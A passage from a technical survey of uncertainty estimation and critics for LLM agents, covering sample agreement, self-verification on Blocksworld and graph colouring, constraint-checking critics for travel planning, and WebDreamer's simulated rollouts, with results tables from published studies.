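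Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, tested semantic entropy on trivia and science questions with four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. They took each model's most likely answer and drew 15 further samples. When the wrong answers varied between samples, semantic entropy separated right from wrong with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92, the best result of any training-free method they tried. The result was very different for errors that the model repeated in every sample, as described at the end of this section.

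### Grouping what agents do

Wording matters even less for an agent's actions than for its answers, so a useful score has to group actions by their effect. One run may find an order by its number and another by the customer's email address, and both may then issue the same refund. But two calls to the same refund tool can differ only in whether the money goes to a card or to store credit, and that one argument can decide whether the task succeeds.

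Several actions may also be equally good. For example, looking up the order and confirming the customer's identity can both be reasonable first steps, so a split between them is weak evidence that the agent will fail. Sampling at every step also requires many more model calls. Five candidates at each of 20 steps take 100 calls instead of 20, which is why *From Uncertainty to Action* left sampling-based scores out of its comparison.

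Comparing the results of whole runs avoids counting equally good steps as disagreement, since different steps can lead to the same result. But every extra run takes real actions, so the method needs a copy of the environment that the developer can reset.

Bouchard and Chauhan (2026), in *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*, compared several ways of doing this in simulated environments. They tested five models, most of them small, on three domains of the customer-service benchmark τ²-bench and on the multi-turn tool-use benchmark BFCL-v4. For each task they recorded one reference run, sampled three more with some randomness, and measured how well agreement with the reference run predicted its success. For comparison, they asked the model to read the reference run and judge whether it had succeeded.

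| What is compared | When two runs agree | Extra work per task | Mean AUROC | Highest AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closing messages | A language-inference model finds no contradiction | 3 runs | 0.603 | 0.832 |
| Tools used | The set, mix or order of tools is similar | 3 runs | 0.705 | 0.849 |
| Outcomes | An LLM judge finds that both reach the same result | 3 runs and 3 judge calls | 0.686 | 0.868 |
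| Nothing; the model assesses its own run | – | 1 call | 0.691 | 0.885 |

The simplest tool comparison divides the number of tools that both runs used by the number that either used. If one run uses the lookup, cancel and refund tools, and the other uses lookup, cancel and voucher, they share two tools out of four and score 0.5. This ignores arguments, so a refund of $40 and one of $400 count as the same action. The outcome comparison uses the full transcripts and can detect the difference, but it again requires a judge prompt. The judge decides only whether two runs have equivalent outcomes, not whether either is correct. Among pairs whose equivalence could be checked against the database, 88% of those the judge called equivalent were, and it identified 93% of the equivalent pairs.

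The averages in the table use the best score of each kind for every model and benchmark. This favours the tool comparisons, which had four variants, over the outcome comparison, which had one. Even so, three extra runs added little on average over asking the model a single question. They clearly helped in one case, Qwen3.5-9B on airline tasks, where the model's assessment of its own runs was no better than chance but outcome agreement reached 0.868.

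Bouchard and Chauhan also report how well the length of the reference run predicts success, assuming that shorter runs go better. This takes even less compute to measure than outcome agreement and predicts almost as well. Averaged over the 15 combinations of model and τ²-bench domain, the number of turns alone gives an AUROC of 0.66, against 0.68 for outcome agreement. Agreement may predict success largely because hard tasks produce long and varied runs.

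Resampling single steps did worse. Bouchard and Chauhan replayed GPT-4o-mini's airline runs and drew five alternatives for each next action. The best resulting score had an AUROC of 0.588, on only 50 tasks. Because the alternatives were never carried out, the method can't show whether they would have led to the same outcome or whether the agent would have recovered from them.

### Filtering works better than voting

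In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) tested agents built on stronger models. Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro each answered 200 HotpotQA questions ten times, using tools to search for documents, read them and submit an answer. The models were right 82–87% of the time on questions where their ten runs took at most two distinct sequences of actions, and 41–65% of the time where they took four or more. Agreement predicted failure with an AUROC ranging from 0.62 for Claude to 0.78 for Gemini. These figures are slightly inflated, because each uses the measure of agreement that worked best for that model on the same questions.

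Question difficulty again explains part of the link between agreement and accuracy. After Mehta controlled for how often all four models got a question right, agreement still predicted accuracy for three of them, but the correlation for Claude was almost zero.

In one test on 100 questions, three models' ratings of their own confidence had AUROCs of 0.48 to 0.55, close to chance, while agreement among their samples scored 0.65 to 0.74. But Bouchard and Chauhan found that the two methods performed about equally well on average. The studies used different tasks, models and wordings of the confidence question, so a developer would have to test both methods on their own agent.

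Mehta then used agreement in two ways. A majority vote over three runs raised accuracy by two points at most. The second method answered only when all three runs agreed, and withheld the rest:

| | Accuracy, one run | Majority of three | Accuracy when all three agree | Share of questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.6% | 75.6% | 87.2% | 53.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.5% | 82.2% | 87.8% | 61.8% |
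| GPT-5 | 79.6% | 80.1% | 88.1% | 55.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2% | 72.3% | 73.4% | 64.7% |

Mehta attributes the weak vote to early wrong actions, such as a poor first search, that commit the agent to a wrong path and often recur across runs. The filter does better, but it withholds many good answers. GPT-5 alone answers 79.6% of all questions correctly. With the filter, it answers 55.2% of the questions and gets 88.1% of those right, which is 49% of the total. As a critic, unanimity therefore accepts about 61% of GPT-5's right answers (a) and 32% of its wrong ones (f). For Gemini, the same calculation gives 66% and 62%, so unanimity on the final answer is nearly worthless as a critic. Yet the number of distinct action sequences predicted Gemini's failures better than any measure did for the other models.

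Detecting wrong answers almost perfectly doesn't guarantee better results. Sethi tested a gate that gave a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, three reworded versions of the prompt and replaced its answer with a fresh sample if fewer than half of the replies matched. In one set of tasks the agreement score had an AUROC of 0.990, but the gate changed none of the outcomes and took 4.32 times as many calls. The model's new answers to the tasks it had failed were also wrong, so r, the share of wrong answers that a revision corrects (see the previous section), was zero.

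A null result of this kind can also come from the experiment's design. In Sethi's follow-up with a larger model, the gates that relied on reworded prompts never replaced an answer on any of 60 GSM8K problems, so the comparison couldn't show whether replacement works. In a related test on the same problems, the gate could reach only four errors, but a statistically significant result required six changed outcomes, so even a perfect corrector would have failed. Sethi recommends counting the actor's errors before running such a comparison.

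### Errors the model makes every time

An error that appears in every sample produces perfect agreement. Tan and colleagues call this a self-consistent error, and on such errors the AUROC of semantic entropy fell to between 0.36 and 0.54. When all 16 answers mean the same thing, the entropy is zero, its lowest possible value, so the wrong answer is rated as safe. Across nine Qwen and Llama models of 1 to 72 billion parameters, inconsistent errors became much rarer as models grew, while self-consistent errors stayed about as common or increased slightly. An agreement score therefore misses a larger share of a bigger model's errors.

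Mehta's agents fit this pattern. In 61% of Claude's errors, the model had taken at most two distinct paths in ten runs, compared with 25% of Llama's. But among the hard questions that models were consistently marked wrong on, about 30% of the answers were right and only worded differently from the key, such as "Pasek and Paul" for "Pasek & Paul".

In Bouchard and Chauhan's data, the judge found the same outcome in 95% of pairs of successful runs, 40% of pairs of failed runs, and 22% of pairs with one success and one failure. When an agent usually fails, matching failures can outnumber matching successes. GPT-4o-mini completed only 11% of the telecom tasks, and outcome agreement on them had an AUROC of 0.34. The runs that agreed more tended to be failures, so a developer who treated agreement as confidence would have tended to keep the wrong runs. The AUROC is imprecise because there were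 only 12 successes.

More samples from the same model can't expose an error that it always makes, but a different model might. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B repeated one wrong answer every time. Tan and colleagues therefore fed each answer to a second model and trained a small classifier on that model's internal activations. Combining it with a similar classifier on the first model raised the AUROC on self-consistent errors from 0.69–0.79 to 0.79–0.88, even when the training questions came from a different dataset. The method needs labelled answers and access to both models' activations, which commercial interfaces seldom provide.

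## Checking plans against constraints: Blocksworld and travel planning

Checking against an explicit rule can catch a mistake even when the model makes it in every sample. For example, a rule that a refund can't exceed what the customer paid will flag an excessive refund even if every sample agrees on the amount. In planning tasks, the rules are often complete enough for a critic to find the step at which a plan fails. The model can apply the rules itself, in text, or a program can apply them.

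### One plan checked by hand

Blocksworld is a standard test problem for planning software. Blocks stand on a table or on each other, and a robot arm that holds one block at a time has to rearrange them. The arm has four actions, each with preconditions and effects on the state. A block is "clear" if nothing is on top of it and the arm isn't holding it.

| Action | Preconditions | Effects |
|---|---|---|
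| Pick up X | X is clear and on the table; the arm is empty | The arm holds X |
| Put down X | The arm holds X | X is clear and on the table; the arm is empty |
| Unstack X from Y | X is on Y and clear; the arm is empty | The arm holds X; Y is clear |
| Stack X on Y | The arm holds X; Y is clear | X is on Y and clear; Y is not clear; the arm is empty |

Suppose that B sits on A, A is on the table, and the goal is to have A on B. A tempting plan is to pick up A and stack it on B. But picking up A requires A to be clear, and B is on top of it. The discrepancy for a plan can be defined as

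d = violated preconditions + unmet goal conditions

If the check stops at the first impossible action, this plan has one violated precondition and one unmet goal condition, so d = 2. If the check skips that action and continues, stacking A on B also fails because the arm isn't holding A, so d = 3.

A correct plan takes four steps:

| Step | Preconditions | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Unstack B from A | B is on A and clear, arm empty: all hold | Arm holds B; A is clear, on the table |
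| Put down B | Arm holds B: holds | A and B are clear, on the table; arm empty |
| Pick up A | A is clear and on the table, arm empty: all hold | Arm holds A; B is clear, on the table |
| Stack A on B | Arm holds A, B is clear: both hold | A is on B; arm empty |

No action violates a precondition and the goal holds at the end, so d = 0. Other values of d are less informative. An empty plan breaks no rule and leaves one goal condition unmet, so it has d = 1. That score is better than the tempting plan's and no worse than the score for the first two steps of the correct plan, even though those steps are half of the solution.

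Here the goal representation g is a formal condition, and the critic calculates the situation s by applying each action's effects to the starting state, without moving any blocks. A program that does this correctly is a sound verifier, meaning it never accepts a plan that is incorrect under the rules it was given (f = 0). It also accepts every correct plan, so the agent succeeds whenever the actor produces one within its allowed attempts.

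### GPT-4 as its own verifier

For many problems, checking a solution is much easier than finding one, so many researchers expected that language models could reliably check their own plans. In graph colouring, for example, the task is to colour the points of a network so that no two connected points share a colour. Finding such a colouring can be very hard, but a program can check one by looking at each connection once.

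Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models on Reasoning and Planning*, doubt that this reasoning applies to language models. They argue that the computational difficulty of a task should matter little if a model mostly retrieves text that resembles its training data. They tested GPT-4 on graph colouring, on Blocksworld and on the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers with arithmetic to make 24. A fourth task, Mystery Blocksworld, keeps the rules of Blocksworld but gives everything a misleading name, so that putting a block down becomes "succumb".

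GPT-4 proposed a solution, and a separate GPT-4 call judged it and wrote a critique. If the verdict was negative, the next prompt contained all earlier attempts and critiques, for up to 15 rounds. To find out which part of the loop fails, Stechly and colleagues looked separately at the verdict, the written critique and the actor's use of the critique. They also ran versions in which a sound verifier took over the checking. Each figure for accuracy comes from 100 problems (all figures in %):

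| | Game of 24 | Graph colouring | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer, no check | 5 | 16 | 40 | 4 |
| GPT-4 checks itself | 3 | 2 | 55 | 0 |
| Sound verifier, reports only that the answer is wrong | 36 | 38 | 60 | 10 |
| Sound verifier, reports the first error | 38 | 37 | 87 | 8 |
| Sound verifier, reports every error | – | 34 | 83 | 6 |
| Sound verifier, 15 fresh samples, no feedback | 28 | 40 | 68 | 9 |
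| Majority vote over 15 samples | 6 | 14 | 42 | 4 |
| GPT-4's false acceptance rate | 10 | 7 | 19 | 0.5 |
| GPT-4's false rejection rate | 21 | 96 | 15 | 97 |

Self-checking lowered the score on three tasks and raised it on Blocksworld. On graph colouring, GPT-4 accepted 5 of 118 correct solutions and 25 of 382 wrong ones. It was more likely to accept a wrong colouring than a right one, which makes retrying harmful. Its 72% accuracy is misleading, because rejecting every colouring would have scored 76%. On graph colouring and Mystery Blocksworld, the loop rejected nearly all correct answers and ran out of rounds on later, worse ones.

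The Game of 24 result is harder to explain. With the error rates in the table and a first-answer accuracy of 5%, the retry formula predicts a success rate of about 26% after 15 rounds, but the measured rate was 3%. One likely reason is that Stechly and colleagues measured the error rates on puzzles 1 to 1,000, ordered by how long people take to solve them, but ran the loop only on the hardest, 901 to 1,000. GPT-4 may well have judged those less accurately. The formula also assumes that attempts are independent, but each new attempt followed a growing list of failures and doubtful critiques.

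Many of the critiques got details wrong. On graph colouring they cited connections that didn't exist, and on the planning tasks they often misjudged whether a precondition held. Of the expressions that did equal 24, GPT-4 calculated the value correctly for 81.6% but accepted only 79.1%, so it sometimes rejected an answer after calculating its value correctly.

Stechly and colleagues conclude that the content of feedback made little difference, and that most of the gain came from having enough guesses and a sound verifier. This fits three of the four tasks, where reporting the error changed the score by at most four points, but in Blocksworld, reporting the first error raised the score from 60% to 87%. A likely explanation is that a plan's steps are ordered, so a message that step 3 is impossible also shows which steps to keep.

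With 15 samples per puzzle, checking the samples with a sound verifier solved 28% of the Game of 24 puzzles, while taking a majority vote solved 6%. A correct answer was among the samples more often than it was the most common one.

### Checking one action at a time

Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, reached a much more favourable result without a separate verifier. Their critic is the same model as the actor, but it is prompted to check each action by copying out the preconditions, deciding whether each one holds and writing down the resulting state, as in the four-step table above. It then returns one of three verdicts: correct, wrong or goal not reached. The actor sees 16 solved problems before it starts and can revise its plan up to ten times.

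Most of the tests used Gemini 1.5 Pro. Besides Blocksworld, they covered Logistics (delivering packages by truck and plane) and Mini-Grid (moving a robot through rooms with keys). The last column of the table shows the same loop with VAL, a standard program for checking plans, in place of the model's own verdict (accuracy in %):

| Task and model | No critique | Self-critique | VAL as critic |
|---|---|---|---|
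| Blocksworld, 3–5 blocks, Gemini 1.5 Pro | 49.8 | 85.5 | 91.5 |
| Blocksworld, 3–7 blocks, Gemini 1.5 Pro | 57.2 | 79.5 | 92.7 |
| Mystery Blocksworld, Gemini 1.5 Pro | 22.3 | 35.2 | 37.3 |
| Logistics, Gemini 1.5 Pro | 60.7 | 93.2 | 95.0 |
| Logistics, harder set, Gemini 1.5 Pro | 18.9 | 32.8 | 38.8 |
| Mini-Grid, Gemini 1.5 Pro | 57.7 | 75.2 | 79.8 |
| Mini-Grid, harder set, Gemini 1.5 Pro | 39.7 | 43.5 | 52.3 |
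| Blocksworld, 3–5 blocks, GPT-4o | 42.8 | 64.2 | – |
| Blocksworld, 3–5 blocks, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 68.0 | 89.5 | – |

This critic rarely rejected a correct plan, and most of its errors were false acceptances. GPT-4 had the opposite problem on graph colouring and Mystery Blocksworld. Repeating the check reduces false acceptances more easily than false rejections if a single rejection sends the plan back. On 1,000 Blocksworld problems with 3 to 7 blocks, requiring a plan to pass two checks instead of one raised accuracy from 79.7% to 84.5% and roughly doubled the number of model calls. A majority vote over five checks reached about the same accuracy, 84.6%.

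A critic can reach a correct verdict and give a wrong reason for it. In one check that Bohnet and colleagues reproduce in full, the critic rejects a plan at its ninth step, "pick up b2". It gives the correct reason that another block is on top of b2, but it also gives the false reason that b2 isn't on the table. The plan put b2 there at the fourth step and never moved it again. This mistake wouldn't reach a program that reads only the verdict, but it does reach the actor, which receives the whole text.

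### Why the two results differ

The studies' results conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Self-critique helped on ordinary Blocksworld in both, by 15 points with GPT-4 and by 36 with Gemini. Bohnet and colleagues did not test graph colouring or the Game of 24. The results conflict directly on the size of the Blocksworld gain and on Mystery Blocksworld, where GPT-4's score fell from 4% to zero and Gemini's rose by 13 points.

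The newer model can't be the whole explanation, because the notation and a request for step-by-step reasoning also affected results when the model was held fixed. Bohnet and colleagues ran Gemini 1.5 Pro with the critique prompts from the earlier study, one solved example and problems written in ordinary English. Accuracy rose only from 18.5% to 19.2%, or from 20.3% to 29.7% with a version of the prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning. When the problems were written in PDDL, the formal language that planning programs read, accuracy rose from 40.3% to 47.3% with the same prompts, or from 39.2% to 65.0% with the reasoning version.

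The instructions for checking mattered most. Bohnet and colleagues removed them bit by bit, again on Blocksworld with 3 to 7 blocks, where about 56% of first plans were correct:

| Critique prompt | Accuracy after ten revisions | Model calls for 1,000 problems |
|---|---|---|
| Rules of the domain and three-step check of each action | 79.5% | 6,100 |
| Without the rules | 74.4% | 5,800 |
| Also without the three-step instructions | 64.0% | 4,100 |
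| Also without the request to verify each action | 57.5% | 3,400 |

The last version still asks the model to evaluate the plan carefully and reason step by step, yet it gains almost nothing. The number of calls also falls, so a vaguer critic must have ended the loop early by accepting more of the wrong plans. Writing down the state probably helps because each check then needs only the line before it. Without that record, the model has to work through eight earlier moves to tell whether a block is clear at the ninth.

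Giving the critic examples made almost no difference, with 79.7% for eight worked checks and 79.5% for none. Giving the actor examples did help, up to about 16 on Blocksworld, because they improved the plans themselves. The model also has to be capable enough. Gemma 2 27B, a smaller open model, improved modestly on Logistics and not at all on Blocksworld. Neither study ran GPT-4 with the later prompt, so it is unknown how much of GPT-4's failure was due to the prompt.

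Bohnet and colleagues argue that self-critique suits planning better than the reasoning questions on which Huang and colleagues found that it hurt performance, because plans come with explicit rules. They also call it unrealistic to assume that a perfect verifier is available for most planning tasks. They are right about holiday plans, but their own test problems did have one, since the critic's prompt contained the complete rules in PDDL, which VAL can apply without error and with very little compute. Self-critique of this kind is therefore most useful where the rules exist only in prose, but those tasks also showed the smallest gains when Gemini used the older prompts.

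### A bank of critics for travel plans

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, propose a design called LLM-Modulo, which leaves the check to programs wherever possible. The model writes a candidate plan, and a set of critics checks it. Hard critics test correctness, such as whether each action is possible, whether the times fit and whether the plan stays within budget. Soft critics assess things like style or the user's preferences, and may themselves be language models. A controller combines the problems they find into one new prompt, and the model tries again. Once a plan passes every hard critic, it goes to the user.

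The guarantee comes only from the hard critics and is only as reliable as their rules. It covers only the plans the system returns. With VAL as the critic, the loop solved 82% of Blocksworld problems within 15 rounds and about 10% of Mystery Blocksworld problems. In the remaining cases, GPT-4 never produced a valid plan.

Kambhampati and colleagues concede that a conventional planning program solves problems like Blocksworld far more efficiently. But such a program needs the entire problem in a formal language, whereas a critic needs only the part it checks, and developers can add critics one at a time. The researchers compare this arrangement to the planning of NASA missions, where several people and programs each confirm that the plan has no problems in the area they check.

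Travel planning is a natural test because trips have many constraints that nobody would write in PDDL. *Robust Planning with LLM-Modulo Framework* (Gundawar, Verma and colleagues, 2024) uses the TravelPlanner benchmark. A typical request is for a three-day trip from Washington to Myrtle Beach for one person on a $1,400 budget. The model receives tables of flights, hotels, restaurants and attractions and has to plan each day. A format critic first checks that a program can read the plan. Other critics then check the user's constraints, such as the budget and room type, and common-sense ones, such as not eating at the same restaurant twice. The model receives all the errors they find at once and has up to ten rounds to produce a valid plan.

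With the critics, GPT-4-Turbo's success rate over 180 requests rose from 4.4% to 20.6%, and GPT-3.5-Turbo's rose from zero to 5%. The rates start low because a plan must satisfy every constraint to succeed. GPT-4-Turbo's unchecked plans already met 85% of the common-sense constraints and 52% of the user's constraints. The critics raised these shares only to 89% and 62%, but more than quadrupled the number of plans with no violations. They most often flagged problems with cost, accommodation and information that didn't match the tables. These are hard to fix separately, since changing the hotel also changes the total cost.

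A later paper by Gundawar, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), *Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures*, tested newer models and added three scheduling tasks from a benchmark called Natural Plan. The table gives accuracy with one answer and after up to ten rounds with critics:

| | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| TravelPlanner | 2.8% → 15.0% | 8.3% → 23.9% | 4.4% → 25.0% |
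| Trips through several cities | 6.2% → 12.1% | 3.4% → 40.0% | 39.4% → 47.0% |
| Meeting friends around a city | 32.8% → 51.9% | 49.1% → 59.8% | 57.1% → 69.5% |
| Finding a time for a meeting | 36.9% → 61.6% | 56.1% → 83.3% | 72.9% → 88.8% |

Every score rose, but the actor was still the main limit on the hardest trips. For 200 trips through ten cities, the critics raised the number of correct plans from 8 to 15 for Claude and from 0 to 6 for GPT-4o, while GPT-4o-mini still solved none.

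The critics in both studies are the benchmarks' own scoring code, so the agent could revise its plan against the test that would later grade it. Some of the self-correction experiments used answer keys in a similar way. Answer keys exist only in benchmarks, but an agent planning real trips would also have the budget and prices to check against. It would have to extract the budget from the user's message, however, whereas TravelPlanner supplies it as data. If the model misread $1,400 as $4,100, even a sound checker would test the plan against the wrong limit.

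### Checkers that a model writes

A model can do much of the work of writing these critics. In the first travel study, Gundawar and colleagues asked GPT-4-Turbo to write eight of them: room type, cuisine, budget, transport, complete information, varied restaurants, varied attractions and a valid itinerary. The prompt for the budget critic gave the checker's purpose, the plan's format and the available price tables and functions. The programs typically needed only small corrections, such as fixes to syntax or function calls, before they worked as well as the benchmark's own code. Compilers could find many of these errors automatically.

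A prompted critic can make a new mistake on every plan, whereas a program behaves the same way each time, so a person can review it once and then use it for every trip. But any error the reviewer misses stays in the program. For example, if a budget checker doesn't multiply the price of dinner by the number of travellers, it will run without raising an error and approve some plans that are over budget.

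Gundawar and colleagues had the original programs to compare with the corrected ones, but they don't report how often the two agreed. A developer with a new kind of task has no originals, so they can't use this comparison to find faulty checkers, such as those in *VerifierBench* that rejected every attempt.

### A critic that approves each action

The checks so far examine a whole plan before the agent acts. An agent that acts step by step can instead ask a critic to approve each action. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu et al., 2026) tests this on 50 tasks in five domains, including Blocksworld, hospital beds and computer servers. The agent reads the task in English and can use tools to look up the rules or the current state. A hidden PDDL model checks each action, and an impossible action ends the run. In the hospital domain, this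 might be moving a patient into an occupied bed.

The critic is a second call to the same model. It reads the history and approves or rejects every action, as well as the final claim to have finished. If it rejects a proposal, the actor receives the reason and tries again. The comparison is with ReAct, a common agent design in which the model alternates between reasoning and tool calls. The figures combine GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and two Gemini 2.0 Flash models:

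| | ReAct | ReAct with critic |
|---|---|---|
| Solvable tasks solved | 23% | 19% |
| Solvable tasks ended by an impossible action | 67% | 66% |
| Solvable tasks that ran out of steps | 0.6% | 15% |
| Unsolvable tasks recognised | 5 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| Tokens per run | 25,600 | 45,100 |

The critic had approved every impossible action that ended a run. Each of its rejections used up a step, but the difference in success is too small to count as evidence that the critic did harm. With one run per task and only 40 solvable tasks per model, a difference had to be at least 22.5 percentage points to be statistically significant.

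Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues attribute the failure to the critic reading the same history as the actor and being unable to look up the state. The history may lack what the critic needs, because the rules and the current state appear there only if the actor has requested them. Across all the agents tested, 58% of the runs with at least one action contained no request for the current state. But the critic's prompt is also vague. The critic has to judge whether the move is safe and valid, but doesn't have to list preconditions or update the state. In Bohnet and colleagues' experiment, most of the benefit disappeared when the prompt lacked those instructions. Separating the two explanations would require testing a critic with a prompt that includes those instructions, both with and without access to the state.

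The recommended remedy is a sound validator that blocks impossible actions before the agent takes them. An action that would have been a fatal error would then return an error message instead, though whether the agents would recover from it is untested. A validator also wouldn't show that a task is impossible. It would reject every plan for such a task, but the agent couldn't distinguish this from not having found the right plan yet. Planning researchers have separate tools for proving that no plan exists.

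Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues chose models without long reasoning, and the other experiments in this section used models from 2023 and 2024, so current models may check plans much better. VAL already had a false acceptance rate of zero under its rules, so a better model could at most match it on tasks with complete formal rules.

### Constraints that nobody wrote down

A sound verifier accepts only plans that satisfy the rules it checks. In the refund example, a developer might require that the order exists, that the agent cancels it before paying and that the refund doesn't exceed the price. A refund of $40 in store credit satisfies all three. The verifier will catch that mistake only if someone has added a rule that the money must go to the card.

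The same gap can appear in a benchmark. In one task, the goal is to meet as many friends as possible around a city. Gundawar and colleagues describe only one critic for this task besides the format check, and it looks for conflicts of time and place. A plan to meet one friend and skip the other nine has no such conflict. Blocksworld has a milder version of the problem, since a plan can lift a block and immediately put it back without breaking a rule, as the final plan in Bohnet and colleagues' worked example does.

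Kambhampati and colleagues expect users to fill in missing constraints with a model's help, and report that a model could list most of the kinds of critic that travel planning needs. Even a complete list of constraints is of little use without the data to check whether a plan meets them. TravelPlanner's restaurant table gives each restaurant's name, city, cuisine, average price and rating, but not opening hours. A checker using this table can confirm that dinner fits the budget, but not that the restaurant will be open.

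## WebDreamer: simulating an action before taking it

A Blocksworld checker can work out where a plan leads without moving a block, because the rules state what each action does. Most websites don't provide such rules. An agent can click a button to find out what it does, but the click may place an order or send a message, which a retry won't undo. The agent can instead have a language model predict what the click would do, and then judge the prediction. The prediction is called a simulated rollout, and the model that makes it is called a world model.

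*Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?* (Gu, Zhang et al., 2024) introduces WebDreamer, a web agent that simulates candidate actions before taking one.

### One step of WebDreamer

Each step starts from a screenshot of the current page. GPT-4o proposes several actions, such as links to click or text to type, and a second prompt removes the ones that are clearly irrelevant. The world model then describes how the page would change after each remaining action. A further prompt compares the goal with the screenshot and the predicted changes, and rates the result as complete (1), on the right track (0.5) or neither (0). Both the predictions and the ratings vary between calls, so WebDreamer repeats them and averages:

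score(a) = (v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ) / n, where each v is 0, 0.5 or 1

Here v₁ to vₙ are the ratings of n simulations that begin with action a. The agent takes the action with the highest score, reads the real page that results and starts again. The perceived situation s is now a prediction, and 1 − score serves as the discrepancy d.

Gu and colleagues illustrate this with an agent shopping for a disk, which has three candidate actions. In their example, clicking "Electronics" scores 0.8 and wins. The ratings below are invented, but they produce that score:

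| Candidate action | Five ratings | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Click "Office Products" | 0, 0, 0.5, 0, 0 | 0.1 |
| Click "Electronics" | 1, 1, 1, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Type "Disk" into the text box | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.4 |

The rating prompt includes a warning that the predicted changes may be wrong and an instruction to treat implausible ones as a probable failure. But the critic can check the predictions only against the current screenshot and its general knowledge of websites, so if the world model predicts a plausible page that doesn't exist, the critic will probably accept it.

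### Results against reacting and searching

Gu and colleagues compared WebDreamer with two other agents. A reactive agent chooses each action from the current page without looking ahead. A tree-search agent tries several paths on the site itself and backs out of the poor ones. To back out, it resets the site and repeats its earlier actions, which is possible only on a copy that the researchers host. VisualWebArena consists of such copies, whereas the other two benchmarks use live websites. The table gives success rates in %:

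| Agent | World model | VisualWebArena (233 tasks) | Online-Mind2Web (100 tasks) | Mind2Web-Live (104 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactive | – | 17.6 | 26.0 | 20.2 |
| Tree search | – | 26.2 | – | – |
| WebDreamer | GPT-4o | 23.6 | 37.0 | 25.0 |
| WebDreamer | Qwen2-VL-7B | 17.2 | 31.0 | 19.2 |
| WebDreamer | Dreamer-7B | 21.9 | 35.0 | 24.0 |

With GPT-4o as its world model, WebDreamer solved 14 more tasks than the reactive agent on the first benchmark, 11 more on the second and five more on the third. (A breakdown by website in the same paper gives 23.2% for VisualWebArena, which is one task fewer.) Any one of these gains could be due to chance, but across all three benchmarks WebDreamer solved 118 of 437 tasks and the reactive agent solved 88, a difference that is harder to attribute to chance.

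Tree search solved about six more tasks than WebDreamer on VisualWebArena, but took more than four times as long. On the shopping site, the reactive agent averaged 88 seconds per task, WebDreamer 179 and tree search 786. WebDreamer took about as many real actions as the reactive agent, while tree search took two to three times as many. On a live site, any of the extra actions could be irreversible.

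To test whether the gain came from the simulation or just from rating the candidates, Gu and colleagues removed the world model and had the critic rate each action directly. On the shopping tasks, this version did only slightly better than the reactive agent and much worse than the full system. Describing an action's result first evidently helps the critic rate it, much as writing down the state after each move helped Gemini check Blocksworld plans.

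The quality of the description matters too. With the small open model Qwen2-VL-7B as its world model, WebDreamer did slightly worse than the reactive agent on two of the three benchmarks. Gu and colleagues then trained that model to predict the effects of actions, using 3.1 million examples and no reward for completing tasks. To create the examples, a program clicked and typed on web pages at random, and a larger model described the difference between the screenshots before and after. The resulting model, Dreamer-7B, performed nearly as well as GPT-4o.

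### The forerunner, Reasoning via Planning

*Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model* (Hao, Gu and colleagues, 2023) had earlier used one LLM both to propose actions and to predict the state after each. Its method, Reasoning via Planning (RAP), simulates whole plans without acting between predictions. It organises these plans with Monte Carlo tree search, an algorithm known from game-playing programs.

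The search starts from the current state and follows the most promising branch of the tree it has built so far. It then adds new actions to the end of that branch, simulates onwards until the plan ends, and uses the rewards along the way to update its estimates for every action on the path. At each state s it follows the action a with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + w √(ln N(s) / N(s, a))

Q is the action's estimated future reward, N(s) is the number of earlier visits to the state, and N(s, a) is the number of those visits that continued with action a. The second term is large for actions the search has rarely tried, and w sets the term's weight. On Blocksworld, the reward combines the LLM's probability for the action with the number of goal conditions that the predicted state meets. RAP's signal is therefore close to the count of unmet conditions in the previous section, except that a language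 model predicts the state.

Hao and colleagues tested this with LLaMA-33B on 201 problems, grouped by the length of the shortest solution:

| | 2 steps | 4 steps | 6 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-33B, one plan | 17% | 2% | 0% |
| LLaMA-33B, at least one of ten plans correct | 23% | 7% | 0% |
| GPT-4, one plan | 50% | 63% | 40% |
| LLaMA-33B with RAP, 20 rounds of search | 100% | 88% | 42% |

Overall, RAP solved 64% of the problems, compared with about 48% for GPT-4. Sampling ten plans and counting a problem as solved if any of them worked raised the score very little, so RAP's benefit didn't come from extra attempts alone. But RAP also had an advantage over the other methods, because at every state it chose only from actions that the rules allowed.

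### Errors add up over a long simulation

If each predicted step is right 90% of the time and errors are independent, all five steps of a simulation will be right about 59% of the time (0.9⁵). RAP's success rate does fall with length. In a later test with Llama-2 70B and worked examples of mixed lengths, Hao and colleagues found that RAP solved 67% of two-step problems and 9% of twelve-step ones. Prediction errors can't explain the whole drop, because longer problems also have many more possible plans to search.

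Gu and colleagues had WebDreamer simulate one, two or three steps ahead on Online-Mind2Web. All three settings beat the reactive agent, but the advantage shrank beyond one step. The main cause was that, within the simulation, the model tended to imagine whatever action would complete the task, even if the predicted page had no button for it. Every candidate action then seemed to lead to success, so the scores no longer separated good actions from bad ones.

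WebDreamer therefore looked only one step ahead in the main experiments. Because the agent reads the real page after each action, a wrong prediction at one step doesn't carry over into the next simulation. But a one-step simulation can't reveal a problem that appears two pages later, such as a checkout form that offers only store credit.

### The highest score tends to be too high

A second kind of error arises even in a single step, because scores are noisy and the agent picks the action with the highest one. Suppose action A should score 0.5 and always does. Action B should score 0.4, but its score is equally likely to be 0.2 too high or 0.2 too low. B's score is right on average, yet the agent chooses B half the time, whenever it scores 0.6.

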